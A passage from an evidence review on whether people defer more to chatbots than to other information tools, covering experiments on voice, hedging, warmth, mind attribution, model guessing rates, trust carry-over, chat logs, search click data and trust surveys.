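Brand names had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, half of the people saw or heard versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia, and their ratings were about the same. People's general opinions of the tools don't explain the ratings either, since they called online encyclopedias the most trustworthy of the three sources, yet found particular pieces of information more credible when they came from a chatbot or voice assistant.

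Anderl and colleagues suspected the explanation was social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. On a seven-point scale, people in the first experiment rated this feeling at 3.72 for the chatbot, 3.41 for the voice assistant and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. Those who felt it more strongly also found the information more credible. But the researchers didn't vary social presence separately, so finding a text convincing may instead have led people to credit its source with more intelligence.

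Social presence also can't be the whole explanation. The chatbot seemed at least as much like an intelligent being as the voice assistant did, but in the first experiment people were better at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they came from the chatbot. A simpler explanation is that readers can reread a sentence, while listeners usually hear it once. The chatbot may have been at a similar disadvantage to the encyclopedia, because people who watch text appear gradually may find it harder to compare the end of an answer with the beginning.

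The chatbot's text was the same as the encyclopedia's, so it lacked the chattiness of a real reply. The question above it and the typing made it conversational. Participants only watched someone else's exchange, and Anderl and colleagues think the effect would be stronger in a real conversation. That is possible, but someone who can reply can also ask about a sentence that makes no sense. Their paper cites an experiment by Huschens and others that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT's conversational side was less noticeable.

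### "I'm not sure, but..."

A first-person voice can also express doubt. For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine in September 2023. They showed 290 of them answers attributed to "AI system A". The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, and half were wrong. All 404 participants could use any other source. Members of the same team later ran the experiment with the fictional system Theta.

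One group had no AI system, and another saw the system's answers unaltered. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

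| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, compared with plain answers. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which were not statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that "I" made the warning stronger. The only difference between the two groups was that people were less willing to use the system with the first-person hedges.

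In an unplanned analysis, Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong answers separately. Every question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a question wrong after seeing a wrong answer had agreed with it. The acceptance rates can therefore be calculated from Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
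|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

The impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of the wrong answers it appeared in by 15 points within its group, while the first-person hedge reduced it by 8. But people in the first-person group were also less likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" made them doubt only the hedged answer.

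Participants' explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. Someone who thinks a system is limited has reason to doubt all its answers and to be less keen on using it again. But with fewer than 100 people in each group and only four wrong answers per person, this explanation is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

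Randomly placed hedges improved discernment, probably because they sent people to other sources, which were more likely to expose a wrong answer than to overturn a right one. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

First-person wording can therefore coincide with less deference. Kim and colleagues cite earlier marketing research by Oba and Berger, in which personal hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". Both results make sense if a first-person phrase strengthens whatever message it carries, whether a recommendation or a warning. A chatbot that wrote "I'm certain" might then do more harm than one that wrote "it is certain", but Kim and colleagues' experiment included no expressions of confidence. The first-person hedges also didn't make the system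 seem more human, so their effect probably didn't depend on people imagining someone behind the words.

### Warmth

ChatGPT and its rivals usually combine the first person with a friendly manner, which may matter more than the pronoun. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people used a neutral chatbot, while others got the same answers with emojis and emotional words, starting with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further.

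When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral version would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. The evidence is not especially strong (p = 0.030).

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people to trust a chatbot when they are uncertain, because its effect was significant only for wrong answers. But their figures don't show that warmth affected wrong answers differently from right ones. Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with right answers, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.057). The simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more agreeable in general. This would raise overreliance, but people might still tell right answers from wrong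 ones about as well as before.

The warm chatbot also didn't make people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Even if warmth did make people agree with the chatbot more, it may therefore have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

A friendly manner combines several traits, which may have opposing effects. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, had GPT-4 rewrite answers about Icelandic landmarks, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film in the style of different personalities. The 190 participants found information more credible when the chatbot seemed agreeable or conscientious, and less credible when it seemed extraverted or neurotic. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues built was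 agreeable, but its emojis and exclamation marks arguably made it extraverted too. Four of their participants cited its warmth as a drawback and three as an advantage. A calmer friendly manner might have had a larger effect.

### Intelligence and feelings

If a human voice raises deference by making people feel that somebody is there, people who see a mind in a chatbot should follow it more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that whether they do depends on the kind of mind they see.

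In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, so it was right about 62% of the time, as were the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed, because switching to equally accurate advice fixed about as many mistakes as it introduced.

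People also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. They gave it an average of 59 for abilities such as memory and reasoning, but 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. Those who credited it with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. This is close to the idea that people value machines for their objectivity.

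Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general but were no more likely to follow its advice, and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive link between the ratings and following advice. If the researchers had measured only trust, their results would have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people more deferential.

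These are correlations, and nobody varied how ChatGPT sounded, so a conversational style could still raise deference by making a chatbot seem smarter. The task also had little to do with feelings. People comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany may not care whether an adviser seems to understand heartbreak, but they might when deciding whether to leave a partner.

### Wrong answers with a search engine at hand

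Many of the experiments on chatbots and search engines let people use only one tool, which made the chatbot's mistakes harder to catch. In the experiments on hedging and warmth, people could use more than one tool and still accepted many wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues included a group without AI, a baseline that most studies of overreliance lack. On the questions that the AI system got wrong, 33.0% of people who saw its plain answers were right, compared with 64.7% of people without it. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points, even though everyone could search the web. People with the system reported searching for only 19% of the questions, while those without it reported searching for 93%. Those without it also took longer, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6.

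The system was a help when it was right, raising accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. For people to do as well with it as without it, the share of questions it gets right, *p*, would have to satisfy

88.5*p* + 33.0(1 − *p*) = 77.9*p* + 64.7(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 75%. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate system in the same way, when they might check it even less. The researchers had selected the questions so that Copilot would be wrong on half, and newer models might well be right often enough to leave people better off. Their users would still be worse off on the questions the models got wrong.

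Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside their chatbot and, with participants' consent, used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and one participant wrote that after using ChatGPT all day "I kind of blindly trust it". The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on checking.

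People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues attribute this partly to anchoring, in which people look for one source that agrees with the answer they saw first and then stop. Another explanation is that, for each question, they had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results, so anyone who checked could easily find a page that agreed with it. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, a mistake many web pages also make. Bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier. Some of the apparent deference to the chatbot may therefore have been deference to the web.

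People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. They may already have been better at answering such questions, so this is only weak evidence that checking one chatbot against another helps.

### Which parts of the voice matter

Of the four features, expressed confidence has the best evidence, because a few words of doubt changed the answers people gave. Warmth may also change behaviour, but the evidence is mainly one result from one experiment. Speech made answers seem more accurate and errors harder to notice, but these effects were found only in ratings, and speech can't explain why people defer to answers they read. There is almost no evidence that the first-person pronoun alone raises deference.

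In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, expressing doubt had a small effect compared with showing an answer. Seeing the system's plain answers raised agreement with them from 58% to 81%, and putting "I'm not sure" in front of half of them reduced that increase by only about a quarter. Sounding certain doesn't set chatbots apart from older tools either, since encyclopedias usually give the number of bones in the body without qualification, and calculators always show sums that way.

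## Does answering on every topic raise deference?

A chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and football in the same fluent prose, whereas a calculator only does calculations and an expert system for tax law only covers tax law. The worry is that someone who finds a chatbot reliable on football will trust it just as much on medicine, where it may be wrong more often and its mistakes are harder to spot. This argument assumes that chatbots keep answering even when their answers are likely to be wrong, and that people judge them as a whole instead of topic by topic.

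Breadth could also lower deference, because someone who asks a chatbot about everything will sooner or later ask about a subject they know well. Suppose it gets 5% of its answers wrong and the user notices one error in five. Each answer then has a 1% chance of containing an error that the user notices. The chance of having noticed at least one is about 10% after 10 answers and 63% after 100:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

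People can also defer heavily to narrow tools. Half of the participants in Dijkstra's experiment agreed with a faulty legal expert system every time, and a tool's narrow focus may even be part of its appeal.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Chatbots differ widely in how often they answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and calculates how often each model guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in November 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October.

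A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had given Argon's rate as 15%. A revision of the test may explain the drop. The September results are still useful because they include an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and show how many questions each model got right. Argon answered 50% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, with a guessing rate of 51%. For every 1,000 questions, that gives roughly these results:

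| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 13% |

Someone who accepted every answer would get two and a half times as many errors from GPT-6 Astra as from the other model, but also 130 more right answers. The two models had almost the same overall score from Artificial Analysis, 43 and 42, which penalises wrong guesses. A low guessing rate isn't a sign of knowledge, since the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belongs to a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

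An expert system that has no rule for a case makes no recommendation. Argon comes fairly close to this on questions of fact, so a chatbot that covers every topic doesn't have to guess on all of them. An expert system's limits keep it to one field, but within that field a case may match a rule that its builders wrote for other cases. The user then gets the usual formal advice, with no sign that anything is wrong.

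Artificial Analysis tested models without users, so its figures don't show whether people defer less to a chatbot that often declines to answer. They might defer more, reasonably assuming that it answers only when it knows. Or they might become warier of everything it tells them, as people seemed to in Kim and colleagues' experiment when some answers began with "I'm not sure".

### From one answer to the next

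Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so people have to use the answers they have seen to judge how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this judgement. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets that researchers use to test language models on subjects including law, mathematics and logic.

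When the researchers paired questions at random, most estimates didn't change. So they trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

BERT's predictions, based on these responses, suggest that people generalise mainly between related subjects. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change what people expected on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change what they expected in arithmetic. BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average across 10,000 random pairs) than after a right one (32%).

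These results count against the simplest version of the breadth argument, in which a good answer about football makes people trust the next one about medicine. However, the participants had seen only one answer, while a regular chatbot user has seen hundreds. Their unchanged estimates may also have been too high from the start. Someone who already expects a chatbot to be right about everything won't trust it more on medicine after a good answer about football.

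Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model could mislead people more. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. Users of the first model learn to give it only arithmetic, while users of the second may conclude that it can do all three. If each group asks 100 questions of every kind it thinks its model can handle, the first gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is better if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. It is worse if a wrong answer does more harm than that, and a wrong answer about a drug dose could do much more.

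To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers used BERT to predict what people would expect of eight models, and compared the predictions with the models' actual answers. They scored each question as follows:

Score = *b* if the model was right, or *α* × (1 − *b*) if it was wrong

Here *b* is the predicted expectation, from 0 to 1, that the model would be right, and *α* is the weight given to wrong answers. An *α* of 99 suits a person who would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure its answer was right. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them from 0 to 1. A higher score means people could better predict when the model would succeed or fail. The table shows four of the eight models.

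| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when the required certainty was 50% or 90%, but lowest when it was 99%. A likely reason is that a strong model gives people more right answers to generalise from, so they expect more of it even on questions it will get wrong.

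The evidence for this reversal is weak. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differed by only 0.013, and the researchers used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, a score of 0.38 means that people would have given the model, on average, about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. A person who insisted on 99% certainty wouldn't act on a 62% chance, so a low score doesn't mean that anyone would come to harm. The clearer finding is that people would have been poor at predicting the mistakes of all eight models, which date from 2023 or earlier.

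### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the closest test of whether trust carries over between tasks. The researchers gave 240 American adults the same AI assistant for three tasks and scripted it to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. They varied the order of the tasks. Participants answered each of a task's 10 questions themselves or let the assistant answer it. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

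People who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next task with one about 3 points higher. The figure was 4.3 points before the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between people, so part of that link comes from some people being more optimistic about AI in general. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates at the end of a task, the assistant's actual accuracy on that task made no further difference to their starting estimates on the next one.

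The effect on what people did was probably modest. The assistant's accuracy differed by 60 points between pictures and grammar. Even if people's estimates had fully matched its accuracy, those who had just done the picture task would have started the next task with estimates only about 18 points higher than those who had just done grammar. Given the link Biswas and colleagues found between estimates and choices, an 18-point difference would raise the chance of letting the assistant answer from 50% to roughly 58%. People revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, so the difference would have been smaller.

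Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A system's success on one task is some evidence that its makers are competent, and so a reason to expect a little more of it on the next.

Carry-over can also make people defer less. Someone who had just watched the assistant fail at grammar would tend to expect less of it on pictures, where it was nearly always right. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found something similar when people wrote advertisements with AI help in two languages. Those who started in English used the English assistant's drafting feature 28 times, while those who had already worked with a Spanish assistant used it 10 times. Starting in English, however, seemed to make people use the Spanish assistant more. These counts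 are small, and they measure how often people used the feature, not whether they accepted bad text.

Participants in the three-task experiment saw the correct answer after every question, so they could soon correct a mistaken first impression. Chatbot users often lack this feedback. A programmer finds out quickly whether a chatbot's code runs, but a tenant may never learn whether its advice about a lease was sound. So if a chatbot's success at programming makes someone trust it even slightly more on law, that extra trust could last a long time.

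People trust chatbots more for some tasks than for others. The university students surveyed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) trusted it more for coding than for explaining things or finding references, and Warren and colleagues found scepticism about medical answers. But the students who trusted ChatGPT more on demanding or factual tasks also tended to trust it more overall, so people may form a general impression of a chatbot as well as judging it task by task.

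### One faulty gauge

Aircraft crews and drone operators had a similar problem before chatbots existed, because their control panels combine several automated aids that may not be equally reliable. An operator who sees one aid fail can lose trust in only that aid, or can start doubting the whole panel. Researchers call the second response system-wide trust.

Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people trust automated aids separately or as a unit. In their study, 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. People tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so the less reliable aid lowered their trust in the more reliable one. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*,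 by Winter, Rice and colleagues, cites two further studies with the same result, though Rice worked on all of them.

It is less clear whether this happens with everyday products. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, say it is unresolved whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails will also lose trust in the car's other automated features.

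If people judge separate devices on a panel as a group, they could easily do the same with a chatbot's answers on different topics, which all appear in one window and in one style. But on the panel, distrust spread from one device to the others. If the same happens with chatbots, an obvious mistake about football would make people trust a chatbot less on medicine too, and so defer to it less. Answering on every topic would raise deference only if trust spreads more than distrust. This could happen if people notice a chatbot's successes more often than its failures, which is likely when the failures are plausible statements about subjects they don't know.

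### General and specialist tools

A specialist label can also raise trust. In one experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated answers to medical questions. Researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI-written answers more when the label credited a doctor than when it credited an AI system, but the doctor label had no clear effect on their trust in inaccurate AI-written answers. Because the doctor label implied a human writer as well as a specialist, we can infer little from this result about how people would treat a chatbot that covered only medicine.

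Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether breadth raises deference. Biswas and colleagues had everyone use one assistant for all three tasks, so they couldn't compare it with three separate ones. A test could give two groups the same answers about cooking, tax and medicine, with errors planted only in the medical ones. One group would get them all from a single assistant, and the other would use a different assistant for each subject, labelled as a specialist. If trust carries over from one subject to another, the group with the single assistant should accept more of the wrong medical answers after getting correct answers on cooking and tax. If the specialist label matters more, the other group should accept more.

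## Usage records and surveys

In most experiments, researchers choose the questions and decide which tools people may use. Saved conversations and browsing histories come from people who asked their own questions and could use any tool. But nobody planted errors in the answers or marked which were right, so researchers can't use these records to measure overreliance or discernment. The records contain only traces of checking, such as a sceptical reply or a click on a source.

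### Replies to chatbots

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Nearly two-thirds came from conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect theirs. In 368,644 cases, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. In 28.7% of these cases, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed it by calling it wrong or proposing another.

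The other 71.3% counted as accepted, but not necessarily because users believed the chatbot. A language model read each exchange and labelled the user's reply as accepting if the user carried on without a visible question or objection. If a chatbot says that a museum closes on Mondays and the user then asks for a restaurant nearby, that reply counts as accepting whether the user believed the chatbot, already knew the opening hours or checked the museum's website before replying.

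Chat records show that a user checked an answer elsewhere only if the user mentions it. A user who is told that a museum is closed on Mondays, then finds that it is open, may come back and say so, which counts as disputing the answer. If the check confirms the answer, the user will probably not mention it, which counts as accepting the answer. The checks missing from the records are therefore mainly those that confirmed an answer.

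Some of the labels are also wrong. A human reviewer agreed with 81% of a sample of the "accepting" labels. If every mislabelled reply was really a question or an objection, and the other labels were right, the share of answers that users questioned or disputed would be

0.287 + 0.713 × 0.19 ≈ 0.42

Biswas and Lin also had to leave out every answer that received no reply, so their figures omit both users who acted on an answer straight away and users who distrusted it and switched to a search engine.

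Doubt was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying answers, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of the answers. This tenth included 14% of the conversations about technical problems but only 5% of those about writing. That fits the idea that people challenge a chatbot more when its mistakes are easy to see, as they often are in code.

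Users were also more likely to challenge answers that contained a web address, though only 1.33% of answers in the saved copies did. The ratio of questioning to accepting was 1.73 times as high for these answers as for those without one, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 1.86 times as high. Links may have helped people find fault, or chatbots may have supplied links mainly on subjects that people already argued about. The tone of an answer mattered much less. Hedged answers drew slightly more questions and objections, and confidently worded answers also drew slightly more objections.

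People don't reply to a page of search results, so there is no equivalent of the 28.7% figure for search engines. Without that comparison, the figure can't show whether chatbot users are unusually trusting.

### Clicks on search pages

Browsing histories record whether people open a source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary above the links.

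| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people ran another Google search or went to a site that wasn't among the results.

Fewer clicks may mean deference, if people believed the summary and saw no need to check it. They may instead mean that people were satisfied because the summary contained what they would otherwise have opened a page to find. Or people may have been asking simpler questions. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound has little reason to click on anything, unlike someone who types "YouTube" to reach the website.

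The researchers later adjusted the same data for the length and form of each search and for differences between people (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when a summary appeared. But their estimates imply that for a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the odds were only about a fifth lower. So the gap was smaller for the kind of search that most often produces a summary. The adjustment can't account for every difference between searches, because a question about ounces and one about a persistent cough may have the same length and form.

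In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people and gave them a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries for some of them, chosen at random. Over two weeks, they reported in ProMarket, the appearance of a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. Because the assignment was random, the summaries must have caused the drop in clicks, and simpler questions cannot explain it.

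The remaining explanations for the drop in clicks are deference and satisfaction. PPC Land reports that the summaries did not improve people's experience of search, which is slight evidence against satisfaction. But people who get an adequate answer with or without a summary have no reason to rate one page above the other.

Someone may also open the first result and believe it without checking it elsewhere. Fewer clicks would show greater deference only if people had used the missing clicks to get a second opinion, and a count of clicks can't show whether they did.

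People can also check a little without clicking, by scrolling down and comparing the excerpts on the page, but click data don't include this checking. In a 2025 Morning Consult survey, 31% of American adults said they looked at an AI summary as often as they scrolled down to the standard results, and only 10% said they always relied on the summary alone.

Clicks from Google searches have continued to fall. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research company SparkToro, which found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click. The figure for 2024 was about 60%, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. SparkToro did not count a further Google search as a click, and the share of searches followed by another Google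 search rose by 7.2 percentage points. Some people may have searched again to check the first answer.

### Stated trust

Surveys that ask the same people about chatbots and search engines show no clear lead for chatbots in trust. In February 2024, Mendel, Singh and colleagues surveyed 281 Americans who had used both for health questions and found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.56; *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, 2025). Participants considered language models less biased and less favourable to advertisers than search engines, but also less useful. Mendel and colleagues suggest that these views offset each other, because trust depends on both how competent a source seems and whose interests it seems to serve.

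Of the 281 users, 57% thought the language model seemed more human than the search engine, and 11% thought the opposite. Seeming more human evidently wasn't enough to make users trust chatbots more than search engines, although it may have partly made up for chatbots' perceived lack of usefulness. For health questions, 62% of users usually turned to a search engine first and 14% to a language model.

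*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) reports a Norwegian survey experiment that compared ChatGPT with Google and Wikipedia on six aspects of trust. People rated Google as more functional and reliable than ChatGPT, but equally helpful. They rated ChatGPT as more helpful than Wikipedia. The three tools did not differ significantly on ability, benevolence and integrity, which researchers more often use to describe trust in people.

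Hoem and Ervik also reminded people of the warning on ChatGPT's website that it may give incorrect information. The reminder had no measurable effect on people's trust, perhaps because they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Li and Aral's AI label also had little effect on trust, but highlighting particular doubtful claims lowered it.

People give different reasons for trusting different tools. In the focus groups in Penn State's *In ChatGPT we trust?*, participants liked Google because it offered diverse results and labelled its advertisements. They trusted Wikipedia because anyone who spots an error can correct it. ChatGPT's human-like conversation increased their trust in it, but the lack of references made them sceptical of its information. The researchers called the study very small and preliminary, and most participants were in higher education, where they had heard many warnings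 about AI.

People may also use a tool they don't much trust. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* (2025), Wardle, Urbani and Wang listened in 2024 to 27 people thinking aloud as they used Google, ChatGPT and Alexa to look up health questions, including whether the herb St John's wort relieves depression. Participants often used ChatGPT despite doubts about its sources, because it was quick and clear or suggested terms to search for elsewhere. They frequently skipped Google's AI summaries and went to the ordinary results. Pew's browsing records suggest the opposite, but people may be more careful when a researcher is listening.

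Larger surveys show divided opinion on AI answers in search results. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey, found that 53% of American adults who had seen these summaries had at least some trust in them, while 46% had little or none. Only 6% trusted them a lot. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, found that 50% of people who had recently seen such answers trusted them and 20% distrusted them. Distrust may be lower than in Pew's survey partly because respondents could say that they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers.

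The public trusts chatbots less than search engines for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people across dozens of countries trust news from chatbots. According to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 32% trust news from search engines.

However, most of the respondents behind the 20% figure don't use chatbots. Among those who do, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of everyone else. A survey of the whole public therefore understates trust among chatbot users, who are the people who could defer to a chatbot. Their trust may come from good experiences, but people who distrust chatbots are also less likely to start using them.

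Comparisons like these are becoming harder to interpret, because people asked how much they trust Google may now be thinking partly of text written by a language model. Search Engine Journal reported that in a 2026 Pew survey, about six in ten American adults said they read AI summaries in search results and four in ten said they used chatbots to get information.

### Trust beside checking

The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 46% of people who trusted AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This is the opposite of what would be expected if people opened sources mainly because they distrusted an answer. The trusting group may have wanted to read more, or may have come to trust the answers because the sources had supported them. People who distrust an AI answer can also ignore it and go straight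 to the ordinary links.

Chatbot users seem to click through to news sources for somewhat different reasons than search engine users. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 51% of those who clicked through from a chatbot did so for more detail, compared with 59% of those who clicked through from a search engine. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about its source. About a third of people who used chatbots for news also asked them to judge how reliable a news source was, which is a check on the source that relies on the chatbot's judgement.

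The same survey contains a figure that is easy to misread. Only 4% of all respondents said that they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Most of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news at all. Among those who do, 42% said that they always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette. Since about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, the overall figure should be about

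0.09 × 0.42 ≈ 0.04

which matches the 4%.

People probably overstate how often they click. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often opened the sources. Even if they did so for only half the answers they saw, and nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be about 17%. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. The two studies covered different countries, and "often" is vague, but these factors probably don't fully explain such a large gap.

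The evidence at most suggests that people rate chatbots no higher than search engines and still check them less. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people rated the two equally reliable and everyone followed what the chatbot told them, but the rules prevented them from checking with another tool. Jacob and colleagues found much less checking among ChatGPT users, but those users also seemed to trust their tool more. Mendel and colleagues measured trust but not checking, while Pew's browsing study did the reverse.

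*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Yun and Bickmore, comes closest to showing whether people defer more to chatbots than to other sources. In May 2024, they asked 297 people in several countries which sources they had used for health information in the past year, how much they trusted each one, and whether they had cross-checked or followed its information.

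| | Search engines (291 users) | Chatbots (63 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust rating, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-checked the information | 49.5% | 19.4% |
| Followed the information or advice | 63.2% | 48.4% |

The gap in checking is too large to be a fluke, even with only 63 chatbot users. But it rests on people's memories, and people used search engines more often, which gave them more chances to check at least once. The people Mendel and colleagues surveyed had used search engines for health about 6.9 times in the past year and language models 4.7 times. If the same were true here, and a check was equally likely each time people used either tool, the share of chatbot users who had checked at least once would be

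1 − (1 − 0.495)^(4.7 ÷ 6.9) ≈ 0.37

That is nearly twice the 19.4% who reported checking. The same calculation for following advice gives 49%, almost exactly the reported figure. On these rough assumptions, chatbot users followed advice about as readily as search users but checked it less.

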